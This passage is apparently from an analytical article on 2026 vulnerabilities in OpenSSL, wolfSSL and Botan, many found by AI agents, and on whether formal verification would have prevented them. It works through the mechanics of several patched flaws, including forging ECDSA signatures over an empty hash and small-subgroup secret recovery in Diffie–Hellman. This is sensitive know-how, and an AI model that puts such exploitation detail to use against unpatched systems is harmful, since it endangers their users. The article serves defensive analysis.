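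Other flaws appear only after several correct steps. CVE-2026-72897, credited to AISLE and two other finders, occurs only when a server switches partway through a handshake to settings that support a different number of signature algorithms. Servers typically switch settings this way because they host several websites. To reach the memory flaws in QUIC, an attacker generally has to complete a handshake and then follow the protocol closely enough to stay connected. Even then, a sanitizer would not report an error, because the program allocates and uses each piece of memory correctly and the only problem is that it allocates too many.

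A target can miss the CMS overflow by stopping too early. Nearly all the functions Ouzan lists as routes to it are for decryption, so a target that only decodes a CMS message and encodes it again would never call them, even though it would appear to cover CMS.

Fuzzers also tend to miss bugs that need very large inputs, because they work by trying many small inputs quickly. Triggering CVE-2026-7383, whose finders have not declared using AI, takes about a billion characters of text. At four bytes each, 2^30 characters take up 2^32 bytes, which is one more than the largest number that fits in 32 bits, so the calculated size wraps round to zero. OpenSSL reserved a single byte and then copied several gigabytes into it. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to build such an input, but a person or model reading the code can work out that the size would overflow.

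For PKCS#12, the explanation may be simpler. OpenSSL 3.6.0 had no fuzz target for the format, and AISLE found four flaws there. A programmer adding a target would probably test the main function for opening PKCS#12 files, but that would have missed one of the four, CVE-2025-69419. This flaw is in the function that reads a certificate's "friendly name", and the main function reads the name in a different way.

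### Is it the models, the searchers or the code?

Memory errors make up 18 of the 22 flaws that AI found in 2026, but only about half of that year's 41 flaws with no sign of AI use. AI may therefore be good at finding memory errors and poor at finding other flaws.

Gaynor's seven flaws are the best argument against that conclusion. All seven are errors in cryptographic logic or its handling, and he probably used Claude to find them in the same library in the same spring. The one memory error credited to him in 2026, the AES-CFB flaw that AISLE had reported first, is already among the 18. Adding the seven lowers the share of memory errors to 18 of 29, or 62%, which is much closer to the figure for everyone else.

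The search method probably explains more of the pattern. Carlini and colleagues' agents start with files that parse data from the internet, so they will find many parsing flaws. A sanitizer can confirm a memory error within seconds, while an expert may need hours to confirm a suspected logic error. If a company sends maintainers only solid reports, memory errors will therefore make up a larger share of its reports than of the flaws its system flags.

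AI found two resource-exhaustion flaws in 2026, and people who haven't declared using AI found at least 11. But OpenSSL published all 11 from August onwards, when many searchers had turned to QUIC and hardly anyone was declaring AI use. AI may well have found some of those 11 too.

The concentration of flaws in CMS and related formats seems to reflect the code itself. Eight people are credited with finding CVE-2026-28389, one of the missing-parameter flaws in CMS, and only one of them works for AISLE. Others later found the same kind of mistake nearby. These formats have many optional parts, and their code is old and used by few programs, so a missing check can go unnoticed for decades. Neither AISLE nor Anthropic appears to have published a list of the OpenSSL files that its agents searched without finding anything, so it is unclear whether the ciphers and TLS code are cleaner or the agents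 spent less time on them.

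## Can AI find errors in the cryptographic logic?

Six of the eight vulnerabilities that Anthropic's search found in wolfSSL in spring 2026 are logic errors, so AI can find flaws that never crash a program. The most serious of them, CVE-2026-5194, which wolfSSL rated Critical, let an attacker forge a certificate that the library would accept as signed by a genuine certificate authority.

### A signature on nothing

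ECDSA is a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme. The signer keeps a secret number d and publishes the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. Adding n copies of G gives the "point at infinity", the curve's version of zero, so the integer arithmetic below is modulo n.

To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a number e and picks a fresh secret number k. The signature is a pair of numbers: r, which is the x-coordinate of kG, and s = (e + rd)/k. The verifier knows Q but not d or k, and calculates:

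u1 = e/s
u2 = r/s
R = u1G + u2Q

The signature is valid if R's x-coordinate equals r. This works because Q = dG, so R is (e + rd)/s times G, which is kG again.

The hash e is the only link between the signature and the message. Without the private key, anyone can pick two numbers a and b, calculate R = aG + bQ, take r from R's x-coordinate and set s = r/b. That pair passes the check for any message whose hash is e = as. Normally this is harmless, because nobody can find a message that hashes to a number fixed in advance. But if the verifier uses e = 0 for every message, a forger can choose a = 0, so that R = bQ and the pair is valid for any message.

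wolfSSL could end up with e = 0 because it used two different labels to decide how to check one signature. A certificate names the algorithm that its issuer supposedly signed it with, and wolfSSL used that name to choose how to hash the certificate. It used the type of the authority's key to choose the verifier. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* traces the flaw to a missing check that the two agree. If a certificate named Ed25519, a scheme that does its own hashing, wolfSSL skipped the hash and left its length at the starting value of zero. If the authority's key was an ECDSA key, wolfSSL then passed this empty hash to the ECDSA verifier, which had a maximum length for hashes but no minimum. It read the empty hash as zero.

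Each part was reasonable on its own, since skipping the hash is correct for Ed25519 and a legitimate ECDSA certificate never produces an empty hash. To forge a certificate, an attacker needed only the certificate authority's public key, which is in every copy of the authority's own certificate. The attacker could then impersonate any website to a wolfSSL client whose traffic they could intercept.

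Anthropic reported the flaw on 26 March, and wolfSSL released a fix on 8 April. The proposed patch rejected certificates whose two labels disagree, and Anthropic also advised rejecting empty hashes. Anthropic's record includes no test program, but readers can check the algebra by hand.

The wolfSSL 5.9.1 release notes, which Solar Designer (2026) reproduced on a security mailing list in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, give a milder description. They describe overly short hashes in several signature schemes as "reducing the security of certificate-based authentication". That is accurate for a hash that is merely short, but a zero-length hash removes the security altogether.

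### Multiplying the message by zero

CVE-2026-5466, the missing range check in wolfSSL's ECCSI code, is a simpler case of the same algebra. An ECCSI signature also contains two numbers, r and s. The verifier calculates

J = s(hG + rY)

and accepts if J's x-coordinate equals r. Here h is a hash that covers the message, and Y depends on the signer's identity. If s = 0, everything in the brackets disappears, including the message and the identity, and J is the point at infinity. That point has no x-coordinate, but wolfSSL treated it as 0. A signature with r = 0 therefore passed, for any message from any claimed signer.

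The standard requires both numbers to be at least 1. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl*, wolfSSL already enforced this in its ordinary ECDSA code, and the fix adds the same check to ECCSI. The fix also rejects the point at infinity before the final comparison, in case some other input produces it.

Both flaws were among 21 vulnerabilities fixed in wolfSSL 5.9.1. Anthropic's search found eight of the 21, and only two of those are memory errors, according to the descriptions that Solar Designer reproduced. Of the other 13, two are logic errors and nearly all the rest are memory errors. This is good evidence against the idea that AI is mainly suited to finding memory errors, though they make up most of its declared finds in OpenSSL. wolfSSL's own fuzzing may have removed the easiest memory errors before Anthropic started, but outside researchers still found many.

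### Did AI find the OpenSSL flaws?

OpenSSL's best examples of logic errors are Alex Gaynor's seven flaws, which count only as probably AI-found.

The wolfSSL release notes lend some support to that label. They credit Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic for CVE-2026-5194 without mentioning Claude, but Anthropic's record attributes the discovery to Claude. A credit to an Anthropic employee can therefore refer to a discovery by the model. Gaynor also co-wrote, with Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic's account of searching software with Mythos Preview. AISLE, a competitor, guessed that he was "likely using Mythos" when he reported the AES-CFB flaw. None of this evidence is a statement from Gaynor or Anthropic about the seven flaws.

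### A check that used the attacker's own number

One of the seven, CVE-2026-42770, affects X9.42, a form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both sides agree on a large prime p and a number g. Each picks a secret exponent and sends the other g raised to that exponent, modulo p. Each then raises the value it receives to its own secret exponent, modulo p, and both get the same result.

The powers of g repeat after q steps, where q is a prime that divides p − 1. The quotient (p − 1)/q is called the cofactor. The powers of some other numbers repeat much sooner. If an attacker sends a value Y whose powers repeat after three steps, the victim's result can be only one of three numbers, and the secret determines which. The victim must therefore check that Y^q = 1 modulo p, which is true for powers of g but not for values like this.

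OpenSSL made this check, but it used the q that came with the other side's key. It confirmed that the other side's p and g matched its own but did not compare q.

To illustrate the damage, suppose p = 31, q = 5 and g = 2, so the cofactor is 6. The powers of 2 modulo 31 cycle through 2, 4, 8, 16 and 1. The victim's secret is 4.

| Attacker sends | Claimed q | OpenSSL's check | Victim's result | What it reveals |
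|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5^3 = 1, passes | 5^4 = 5 | The secret is 1 modulo 3; remainders of 0 and 2 would give 1 and 25 |
| 30 | 2 | 30^2 = 1, passes | 30^4 = 1 | The secret is even; an odd secret would give 30 |

Both values would have failed with the victim's own q, since 5^5 = 25 and 30^5 = 30. The attacker now knows that the secret is even and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it must equal 4 modulo 6. Because secrets in this example run from 1 to 4, the secret is 4.

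The victim derives keys from its result but does not send the result openly, so the attacker tries the two or three possible results and checks which one fits the victim's next message. With real key sizes, the attacker repeats this for each small prime factor of the cofactor. Recovering the full secret requires enough of these factors for their product to exceed q. If the cofactor is 2, the attacker learns only whether the secret is odd or even.

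The victim must also reuse its secret across exchanges. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because few systems do this with X9.42 keys, and those that do are mainly some certificate authorities and custom government or company software. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-42770* reproduces part of the fix. OpenSSL's function for comparing parameters already had an option to ignore q, and the new code turns that option off whenever the victim's own key includes a q.

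### Encryption that skips a step

An AEAD cipher needs a fresh initialisation vector (IV) for each message and produces a short value, called a tag, that the recipient checks. Gaynor's reports include several errors in how OpenSSL handled the IV or the tag, though the cipher itself was sound.

In CVE-2026-45445, OpenSSL ignored the IV when a program used AES-OCB through EVP_Cipher, an older one-shot function. AES-OCB combines each block of the message with an offset before and after encrypting it. The offsets depend on the IV, so the same block normally encrypts differently in each message. OpenSSL's normal streaming functions loaded the IV before processing any data, but EVP_Cipher didn't. Messages encrypted this way under one key therefore all used the same offsets, and two messages with the same block in the same position produced the same encrypted block.

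The tag could also fail to authenticate the message. If the program then called the normal function for finishing a message, OpenSSL loaded the IV at that point and erased the running checksum. The resulting tag depended on the key and the IV but not on the message, so an attacker who had captured one message could replace its encrypted content with anything and reuse the tag.

As with the lost associated data in AES-GCM-SIV, a test that encrypts and then decrypts would probably pass, but a test vector from the standard would have caught the error. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45445 (GCVE-0-2026-45445)* (2026) labels the weakness "Missing Cryptographic Step". OpenSSL rated the flaw Moderate. TLS doesn't use AES-OCB, and OpenSSL's documentation already advised against EVP_Cipher.

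CVE-2026-45446 concerns messages with no encrypted content. Their unencrypted associated data might still contain a command or an account number that the authentication tag is supposed to protect. For AES-GCM-SIV, OpenSSL calculated the expected tag only when a program passed in encrypted data. If the program instead went straight to the final check, the expected tag was still 16 zero bytes. An attacker without the key could therefore send any associated data with an all-zero tag, and OpenSSL would accept it. The related cipher AES-SIV had the same fault, but only if a program reused its decryption state without setting the key again. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because none of its built-in protocols uses either cipher.

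Researchers later found related mistakes in nearby code. In August, Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology reported that EVP_Cipher skipped the tag check for empty messages with AES-OCB and ChaCha20-Poly1305 (CVE-2026-75803). One of Gaynor's reports involved the same function, and the other involved the same special case. Two more flaws in AES-GCM-SIV followed in November, including the lost associated data in CVE-2026-88823. None of the finders has said they used AI. If Gaynor's reports came from an automated search, it missed flaws even in the files where it found others.

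### Letting the sender choose the lock

A CMS message specifies which cipher its sender used. OpenSSL's code for authenticated CMS messages did not check that this was an AEAD cipher (CVE-2026-34182). An attacker could take a genuine message encrypted with AES-GCM, change the specified cipher to OFB mode, which has no authentication tag, and substitute different content. OpenSSL recovered the real message key, decrypted the new content with it, ignored the tag and reported success. If the program then revealed whether decryption had worked, the attacker could use those results in place of the key.

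The sender could also choose the length of the tag. A normal 16-byte tag is practically impossible to guess, but OpenSSL accepted a one-byte tag, which has only 256 possible values.

wolfSSL had almost the same flaw, CVE-2026-5500. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl* credits Mythos Preview with the discovery. wolfSSL's code had an upper limit on the tag's length but no lower one, and did not compare the length with the one stated elsewhere in the message. The fix came out on 8 April, nine days before Gaynor reported the OpenSSL version. Anthropic may have carried the idea from one library to the other, but OpenSSL already had Manizada's report, and two more people reported the flaw independently in late May.

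OpenSSL's code for PKCS#12 files contained another variation, also among Gaynor's seven (CVE-2026-34181). A file could specify a one-byte key for its own integrity check, so a forged file had a 1 in 256 chance of being accepted.

BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of OpenSSL, did not have the CMS flaw. According to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026), its developers had removed the affected code when they split from OpenSSL.

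### The wrong certificate in the chain

When a certificate authority replaces its main key, clients need a reason to trust the new one. The Certificate Management Protocol (CMP) uses a certificate that contains the new key and is signed with the old key. A client that trusts the old key can check the signature and then trust the new key.

OpenSSL's code for this check contained a typing error, CVE-2026-42769. When building the certificate chain, it added the new certificate where the old root certificate belonged, so the check could not establish whether the old key had signed the new one. Other code still compared the issuer's name and the algorithm labels, but an attacker can copy those. A genuine update passed both before and after the fix, so only a test with a forged update would have revealed the mistake.

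The flaw could let an attacker replace the root certificate that clients trust, but only if the attacker already had credentials to send valid CMP messages. These credentials typically belong to a registration authority, which vets certificate requests. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low severity because an attacker would need them.

Claude found a more dangerous mix-up in Botan, a C++ cryptographic library. To decide whether it already trusted a certificate, Botan checked whether its store held one with the same name and key identifier, but never compared the two certificates. Anyone can copy those two fields, so an attacker could put them in a new certificate with their own key. Botan would then treat that certificate as a trusted root and compare it with itself in all the later checks.

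Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* includes the original report of this flaw, CVE-2026-34580. The report is unusually good evidence. The Anthropic researcher who sent it stated that a language model had found the bug, and the researcher had confirmed it by running Botan. Botan accepted the forged certificate, while OpenSSL rejected it. As a control, the researcher gave Botan a forged certificate with an unrelated name, which it correctly rejected. The report also cited the certificate standard, which treats key identifiers as an aid to finding certificates, not as proof of anything. Ten days later, Botan's developers released a patch that added a one-line comparison of the certificates.

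### Who found Botan's other bypass?

Botan also failed to enforce the order of TLS 1.3 messages. This flaw, CVE-2026-34582, became public on 7 April 2026. When a server requires clients to identify themselves with a certificate, the client should send the certificate, a signature and a Finished message before any application data. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34582* (2026), Botan processed application data before the Finished message had arrived. A client could skip all three messages, start sending data and be treated as if it had identified itself. Botan 3.11.1 fixed the flaw.

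Wiz's *CVE-2026-34582* rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.1 out of 10 (Critical) under CVSS 3.1 and 8.7 (High) under CVSS 4.0.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31028 · Randombit · Botan* (2026) credits Ben Smyth with finding the flaw and doesn't mention AI, while OSV lists no finder. Smyth may have used a model, but there is no evidence that he did, so this flaw doesn't count as AI-found. It is easy to confuse with the flaw Claude found, since both let an attacker get past certificate checks in Botan and both fixes appeared in the same week.

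### A padding oracle that was real

CVE-2026-42768, another flaw that Gaynor reported, is a kind of padding oracle that Daniel Bleichenbacher described in 1998. An older way of encrypting with RSA adds padding to a message key so that the result starts with two fixed bytes. An attacker who has intercepted the encrypted key can multiply it by a chosen factor, which also multiplies the padded key inside. If the attacker learns that the altered version still decrypts to something with valid padding, the original padded key must lie in certain ranges. Repeating this with other factors narrows the ranges until the attacker can recover the key.

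A CMS message can contain several encrypted copies of its key, one for each recipient. If a program didn't supply its certificate to OpenSSL, OpenSSL tried every copy and didn't stop after one worked. An attacker could include one good copy and one test copy, and the error code would reveal whether the test copy had valid padding. A second version of the attack applied when the program supplied its certificate but the message had no copy of the key for it.

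The standard defence is "implicit rejection". When the padding is bad, the RSA code returns a fake key that it calculates from the encrypted data and the private key, so the attacker can't tell that anything went wrong. OpenSSL versions after 3.0 already had this defence, but their CMS code explicitly switched it off. The fix switched it on again. The developers decided not to add implicit rejection to 3.0 and older versions because it would change too much in releases that are supposed to stay stable, so those versions remain exposed to attacks of this type.

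OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because it knew of no program that gives a remote attacker the necessary information. The flaw was still real, unlike the padding oracle that Agarwal's ten agents agreed on. The quality of a padding oracle report depends on how accurately it describes what the program does after the padding check.

### Timing leaks

In September 2026, OpenSSL published three timing leaks, all rated Low. Two concern SM2, a Chinese standard for elliptic-curve signatures and encryption.

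| Flaw | What depended on a secret | Where | Credited finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-54872 | Time taken to pad a secret number before multiplication | Brainpool and other curves without their own dedicated code | None named |
| CVE-2026-54875 | Branches and table look-ups during multiplication | SM2 on ARM64 and RISC-V processors | Abhinav Agarwal and Feng Xue |
| CVE-2026-77696 | Time taken by the arithmetic that completes a signature | SM2 on all processors | Vladimir Tokarev |

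A tiny timing leak can expose a private key because of how signatures are computed. In ECDSA, s = (e + rd)/k, where d is the private key and e, r and s are public. Anyone who learned k for a single signature could compute d = (sk − e)/r. Timing usually reveals much less, perhaps a slight hint about the size of k. But each signature gives another equation with the same d, and lattice reduction can combine many such hints to recover it. SM2 uses a different equation with the same weakness.

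None of the people who found these three flaws are known to have used AI, although Agarwal may have. The clearest case of AI finding a timing leak in OpenSSL is still the loop that AISLE reported in 2025.

A model that reads code should be good at finding these leaks. Programmers avoid them by following the rule that secret data must not determine which instructions run or which memory addresses the program reads. A model can look for code that breaks this rule, and it can compare neighbouring code. For example, OpenSSL's dedicated code for the common NIST curves follows the rule, but its general code for other curves did not.

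Reading the source code can't rule out a leak, because the compiler may add one that the programmer avoided. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, records such a case in Botan's AES-GCM code. The source had no branch that depended on a secret, but one version of the Clang compiler added such a branch when compiling for RISC-V processors. A second GCVE (2024) entry reports that Botan's code for ChaCha20-Poly1305 and X25519, when compiled with GCC for some 32-bit processors, could skip an addition if there was nothing to carry.

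An agent therefore needs to test the compiled program, and it has two main ways to do so. It can time an operation many thousands of times, with one fixed secret and with random ones, and check whether the two sets of times differ by more than chance would explain. A difference can show that a leak exists, but finding none is only weak evidence that the code is safe. A short test could easily miss the leak in the general curve code, which was so small that OpenSSL expected an attacker to need a large number of measurements.

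The second way uses Valgrind, a tool that tracks how a program uses memory, instead of a clock. Valgrind warns when a branch or a memory address depends on data the program never initialised. If a tester marks the private key as uninitialised, Valgrind will report each place where the key affects a branch or an address. This detects even tiny leaks, but only in the code that the test runs and on the processor it runs on. It also flags harmless branches, such as one that depends on a finished signature about to be made public. A person or an agent still has to judge each report and check that the secret came from the library rather than from the test itself, as it did in Agarwal's wolfSSL test.

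### Something to compare the code with

Nearly all of these mistakes can be found by comparing the faulty code with a correct version elsewhere, often in the same library. A model trained on many standards and libraries is well placed to notice such differences. For example, wolfSSL already checked the range of ECDSA signatures but not ECCSI signatures, and OpenSSL loaded the IV for AES-OCB in its streaming code but not in the function beside it.

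wolfSSL offers functions that imitate OpenSSL's so that programs can switch between the two libraries. In CVE-2026-5501, one of these functions accepted a certificate without checking its signature when the certificate's issuer had no authority to issue certificates. wolfSSL 5.9.1 fixed the default case, but Anthropic's *ANT-2026-K8YY7WWS · wolfSSL* shows that the fix didn't cover programs that supply their own function to handle each error and decide whether to continue.

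The security firm Calif demonstrated this by giving OpenSSL and wolfSSL the same certificates and a function that continued after every error. OpenSSL reported three errors, including the bad signature. wolfSSL reported only that the issuer lacked authority and never checked the signature. A program set to ignore that error would not have detected that the certificate was forged.

A model has far fewer clues when the code follows the right steps but gets the arithmetic wrong for a few rare inputs. Large-number routines often postpone carries between machine words to save time. This is safe only if the intermediate values stay below certain limits, and a mistake might affect no more than one in 2^64 inputs. The standard defines the correct product but not how to handle carries, so checking the code against it reveals no missing step. Comparing the results with those of a slower, correct routine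 in the same library exposes the error only if a test happens to include one of the rare inputs. To find the error by reading the code, an agent would have to work out the largest possible value at every step, which is close to writing a proof.

None of Gaynor's seven flaws or Anthropic's eight in wolfSSL is an error of this sort. The closest is CVE-2026-5477, which affects wolfSSL's AES-EAX cipher and the CMAC function it uses to make tags. For a message longer than 4 GiB, an attacker could replace the first 4 GiB and the tag would still be valid. That size is 2^32 bytes, so the likely cause is a 32-bit counter that wrapped to zero and made the code treat the next block as the first. A counter that is too small is far easier for an agent to notice than a lost carry in the middle of a multiplication, because finding it takes little arithmetic.

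There is also little evidence that AI can find errors in the order of protocol messages. A model should detect a departure from a standard like Botan's missing Finished check, but the known finder has not said that a model was involved.

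## Which of these flaws would formal verification have ruled out?

Formal verification could have ruled out nearly all of the flaws AI found, but most of them were in code that people rarely verify. Proofs of the ciphers and arithmetic alone would have ruled out only three of the 26 flaws AI found in OpenSSL. Most of the rest were in code that reads messages and certificates.

### If P before, then Q after

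A proof about a function has the form "if precondition P holds before the call, result Q holds after it". For the faulty loop in CVE-2024-9143, which reduces a binary polynomial using a list of exponents, the two conditions could be:

P: the exponents decrease, the last one is 0, and −1 follows it.

Q: the output is the input's remainder modulo the field polynomial, and the loop has changed no other memory.

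The old loop met this standard. It returned the right remainder for the list [163, 7, 6, 3, 0, −1]. With [7, 6, 5, 4, 1, −1] it could write over neighbouring memory, but that list violates the precondition P, so the proof would not have covered it. The proof would not have protected a careless caller unless something enforced P.

To protect that caller, someone must also verify the code that calls the loop by proving that P holds at every call. OpenSSL's conversion function guaranteed that its list ended in −1 but not that the last exponent was 0. An attempt to verify the two functions together would have failed because that second guarantee was missing. Dukhovni's fix added it by rejecting any polynomial without a constant term.

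A proof of OpenSSL's division code would need a stronger precondition than P, namely that the polynomial has no smaller factors. For example, x^4 + x^2 + 1 satisfies P, and the loop correctly computes remainders modulo it. But this polynomial has a smaller factor, so some non-zero values have no inverse.

Some proofs show that a function's result is correct only on the assumption that the function eventually returns. When OpenSSL encrypts a CMS message to an elliptic-curve key, it picks random numbers below the curve's "order" until it gets one that isn't zero. Whenever this loop ends, the number is non-zero. In CVE-2026-107496, which OpenSSL published in November, a malicious certificate could set the order to 1, which left zero as the only choice and made the loop run forever. Only a proof that the loop ends would have required an order greater than 1.

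### Four different guarantees

Memory safety means that code contains no memory errors. Languages such as Rust and Go provide most of this without a proof, through compile-time rules and run-time checks. A failed check usually stops the program, so an attacker may still be able to cause a denial of service. Both languages let programmers bypass the rules or call code written in C.

Functional correctness means that the output matches the specification for every permitted input. The AES-GCM-SIV code that lost its associated data was memory-safe but not functionally correct. Proofs of functional correctness are especially valuable for large-number arithmetic, where tests and AI agents can both miss a lost carry.

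Secret-independent execution requires that two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets execute the same instructions and access the same memory addresses. A simple scalar multiplication breaks this rule. It doubles a point for every bit of the secret number but performs an addition only when the bit is 1, so the secret 1111 takes three more additions than 1000. The code could still be proved functionally correct, because it returns the right answer in both cases. A safer version performs the addition for every bit and, without branching, discards the result if the bit is 0.

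Protocol security means that, as long as the primitives are secure, an attacker who controls the network can't do things like impersonate a server. Researchers usually prove this about a mathematical model of the protocol, and several teams did so for TLS 1.3 during its design. Those proofs did not cover Botan's code, which accepted a client's data before the client had finished identifying itself. Ruling out that flaw would have also required proving that Botan's code followed the model.

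### The verified code already in use

Several widely used products contain formally verified cryptography. The table lists the main verified components and some of the products that had adopted them by 2025. Each guarantee applies only to the verified parts, and most of these products also contain a lot of unverified cryptographic code. ML-KEM is the US standard for key exchange that should resist quantum computers.

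| Component | Verified code | Main guarantees | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL*, from Inria and Microsoft Research | Curves, ciphers and hash functions in C | Memory safety, correctness, secret independence | Firefox, Linux kernel, Python |
| Fiat-Crypto, from MIT | Modular arithmetic for elliptic curves | Correctness for inputs within stated bounds | BoringSSL and so Chrome; Go |
| s2n-bignum, from Amazon | Large-number and curve arithmetic in assembly | Correctness of the machine code | AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library |
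| libcrux, from Cryspen | ML-KEM in Rust | No run-time failures, correctness, secret independence | Firefox, OpenSSH |
| mlkem-native, from the PQ Code Package project | ML-KEM in C and assembly | Memory safety of the C, correctness of the assembly | AWS-LC, liboqs |

Fiat-Crypto shows how a library can enforce a precondition. For arithmetic modulo 2^255 − 19, its 64-bit code stores each number in five pieces of about 51 bits, leaving spare bits in each 64-bit word. The proof of multiplication assumes that each input piece is at most 3 × 2^51 and shows that each piece of the product is at most 2^51.

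A program can add two products and multiply the sum, whose pieces are at most 2 × 2^51. If it adds two such sums before multiplying, the pieces can reach 4 × 2^51, and the proof no longer covers the multiplication. BoringSSL uses separate C types for numbers with small pieces and numbers with larger ones, so the compiler rejects a call that passes the wrong type. OpenSSL's exponent list had no such protection because valid and invalid lists had the same type.

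All five components work at the level of primitives and arithmetic. Researchers have also built verified parsers and a verified TLS implementation, but mainstream libraries still mostly use unverified code to read CMS messages and check certificates.

### Twelve flaws and the proofs they needed

The next table applies this test to twelve flaws. Its answers are original judgements based on the published descriptions, not the results of attempted proofs. The third column gives the narrowest proof that would have ruled out the flaw. An asterisk marks a flaw that was probably, but not certainly, found by AI. A "wrapper" is the code between a program and a primitive, such as OpenSSL's EVP functions.

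| Flaw | Would a memory-safe language have prevented the error? | Narrowest sufficient proof | What the proof must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-9143: invalid field polynomial | Yes, but the program might stop | Wrapper | Every list that reaches the loop contains a final 0 |
| CVE-2025-11187: oversized key in a PKCS#12 file | Yes, but the program might stop | Whole message | The key fits its buffer |
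| CVE-2025-15467: oversized IV in a CMS message | Yes, but the program might stop | Whole message | The IV fits its buffer |
| CVE-2026-45447: PKCS#7 code frees the caller's object | Yes | Whole message | The function frees only its own objects |
| CVE-2025-69418: AES-OCB skips the last few bytes | No | Primitive | The output is right for every message length |
| CVE-2025-9231: SM2 timing leak | No | Primitive | Execution does not depend on secrets |
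| CVE-2026-5466: all-zero ECCSI signature | No | Primitive | Both numbers are in the permitted range |
| CVE-2026-45445*: AES-OCB ignores the IV | No | Wrapper | The IV takes effect through every function |
| CVE-2026-42770*: Diffie–Hellman check uses the attacker's q | No | Wrapper | The other side's value passes the check with the victim's own q |
| CVE-2026-5194: signature on an empty hash | No | Whole certificate | The signature covers the certificate's contents |
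| CVE-2026-34580: false root certificate in Botan | No | Whole certificate | A trusted root is identical to a stored one |
| CVE-2026-34183: unlimited QUIC answers | No | None, unless the specification limits memory | Memory per connection stays below a limit |

These twelve flaws illustrate different kinds of error, so their proportions mean little. The full set of 26 AI-found OpenSSL flaws is more informative, and four of those are in primitives or arithmetic. A proof of the affected function would have ruled out three of the four, though for the SM2 leak the proof would have had to cover secret independence. Ruling out the fourth, CVE-2024-9143, would also have required a proof of the calling code.

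A memory-safe language would have helped with many more of the flaws in this group, since 21 of the 26 are memory errors. Six of those 21 occur because the code assumes a value is present when it is missing. Rust makes the programmer handle the missing value but allows them to do so by stopping the program, so some of the crashes might have remained. A memory-safe language would have prevented none of Alex Gaynor's seven flaws and only two of Anthropic's eight in wolfSSL. Across all three groups, it would have helped with 23 of 41 flaws, or 56%.

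A proof of memory safety would have ruled out only the first of two related flaws in how OpenSSL checks the integrity of PKCS#12 files. A file can specify the length of the key used for its own integrity check. In CVE-2025-11187, OpenSSL derived a key of that length in a 64-byte buffer without checking that it would fit. The January 2026 releases fixed this overflow but still accepted a one-byte key, which made files easy to forge. OpenSSL did not fix that second flaw, CVE-2026-34181, until June. The minimum key length is a judgement about security, and someone has to write it into the specification before a proof can enforce it.

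wolfSSL's empty-hash flaw would have survived a proof of the signature code for the same reason as OpenSSL's polynomial flaw. The ECDSA formula gives a perfectly correct result when the hash is zero. Its security depends on a precondition, that the hash came from the data in the certificate, and wolfSSL's certificate code did not guarantee this.

### A sound cipher behind a faulty interface

A proof of the cipher would not have ruled out the AES-OCB flaw CVE-2026-45445. The cipher correctly encrypted data with whatever offsets it had, but EVP_Cipher called it without first setting those offsets from the IV. The proof would have applied only if the calling code had already set them.

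To exclude the flaw, a specification has to describe sequences of calls. Suppose that a program sets the key K and the IV N and then encrypts a message M. The specification should require the result to be OCB(K, N, M), whichever function the program uses. Similarly, for data that arrives in pieces, the authentication tag should depend only on the joined data:

tag(A1, A2, A3) = tag(A1 followed by A2 and A3)

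Passing associated data in two pieces should give the same result as passing it all at once. OpenSSL's AES-GCM-SIV code broke this rule when the second piece was empty, because it discarded the first. Verified code exists for interfaces that accept data in pieces, such as the hash functions in HACL*.

AISLE found the reverse in AES-OCB, where the interface hid a fault in the cipher code. In CVE-2025-69418, the low-level function processed a message's complete 16-byte blocks but did not advance its pointers. With a 20-byte message, it then processed the first four bytes again instead of the last four. Those last four bytes could remain unencrypted, and the tag did not cover them.

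Programs that used EVP were safe, because EVP passed the complete blocks and the remainder to the cipher in separate calls. Tests through EVP would therefore always have passed, but a proof of the low-level function would have failed if it had to cover lengths that are not multiples of 16.

### Limits that nobody specified

In the QUIC flaw CVE-2026-34183, each step was correct, but OpenSSL stored its answers to path challenges without limit. To rule out the flaw, a specification would also have to limit the memory these answers use. QUIC's standard does not set that limit, and a suitable one depends on the server, so specifications tend to omit it.

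Even a specification that includes a limit can limit the wrong quantity. OpenSSL already stored at most 100 early DTLS records per connection, and a proof of that limit would have succeeded. But OpenSSL kept a buffer of about 16 kilobytes for each record, however small the record was. In CVE-2026-54874, which Amazon Web Services reported, an attacker could make a server hold about 1.7 megabytes by sending roughly 1/1,200 of that amount.

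Some standards set numerical limits that a proof could use. Until a QUIC server has confirmed a client's address, it may send at most three times as much data as it has received. This prevents an attacker from using the server to flood someone else. In CVE-2026-35191, OpenSSL counted an entire datagram once for every packet inside it. A 1,200-byte datagram with three packets counted as 3,600 bytes, so the server could send 10,800 bytes in reply instead of 3,600. The flaw affected only servers that had address validation switched off. Neither the credit for this flaw nor the one for the DTLS flaw mentions AI. Both flaws show that a proof can cover resource exhaustion if the specification includes the right limit.

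### What a proof takes for granted

Even a flawless proof depends on its trusted base, including the specification, which may omit a requirement, as the PKCS#12 example shows. Researchers often run the specification on official test vectors, which catches many copying mistakes but not a missing rule, such as a minimum tag length.

The compiler is another weak point because it can add secret-dependent branches to the machine code when the source code has none, as Clang did with Botan. Amazon's proofs for s2n-bignum avoid this problem by covering the machine code directly, but they still rely on a mathematical model of the processor. A proof of secret independence also assumes that the model lists every instruction whose running time depends on its data, which on some processors includes division.

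Verified code also shares memory with the rest of the program, so a faulty protocol parser in the same process can read a key that a verified cipher handles properly. Heartbleed, for example, could have leaked a private key from a server whose encryption code was perfect.

Finally, a proof about code doesn't establish that the algorithm itself is secure. Even if the code calculates exactly what the standard requires, someone may find a faster way to recover the key. AI has recently found such weaknesses too.

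### Claude's results on HAWK and AES

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks it had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. Each cost about $100,000 in computing, and neither affects a system in use.

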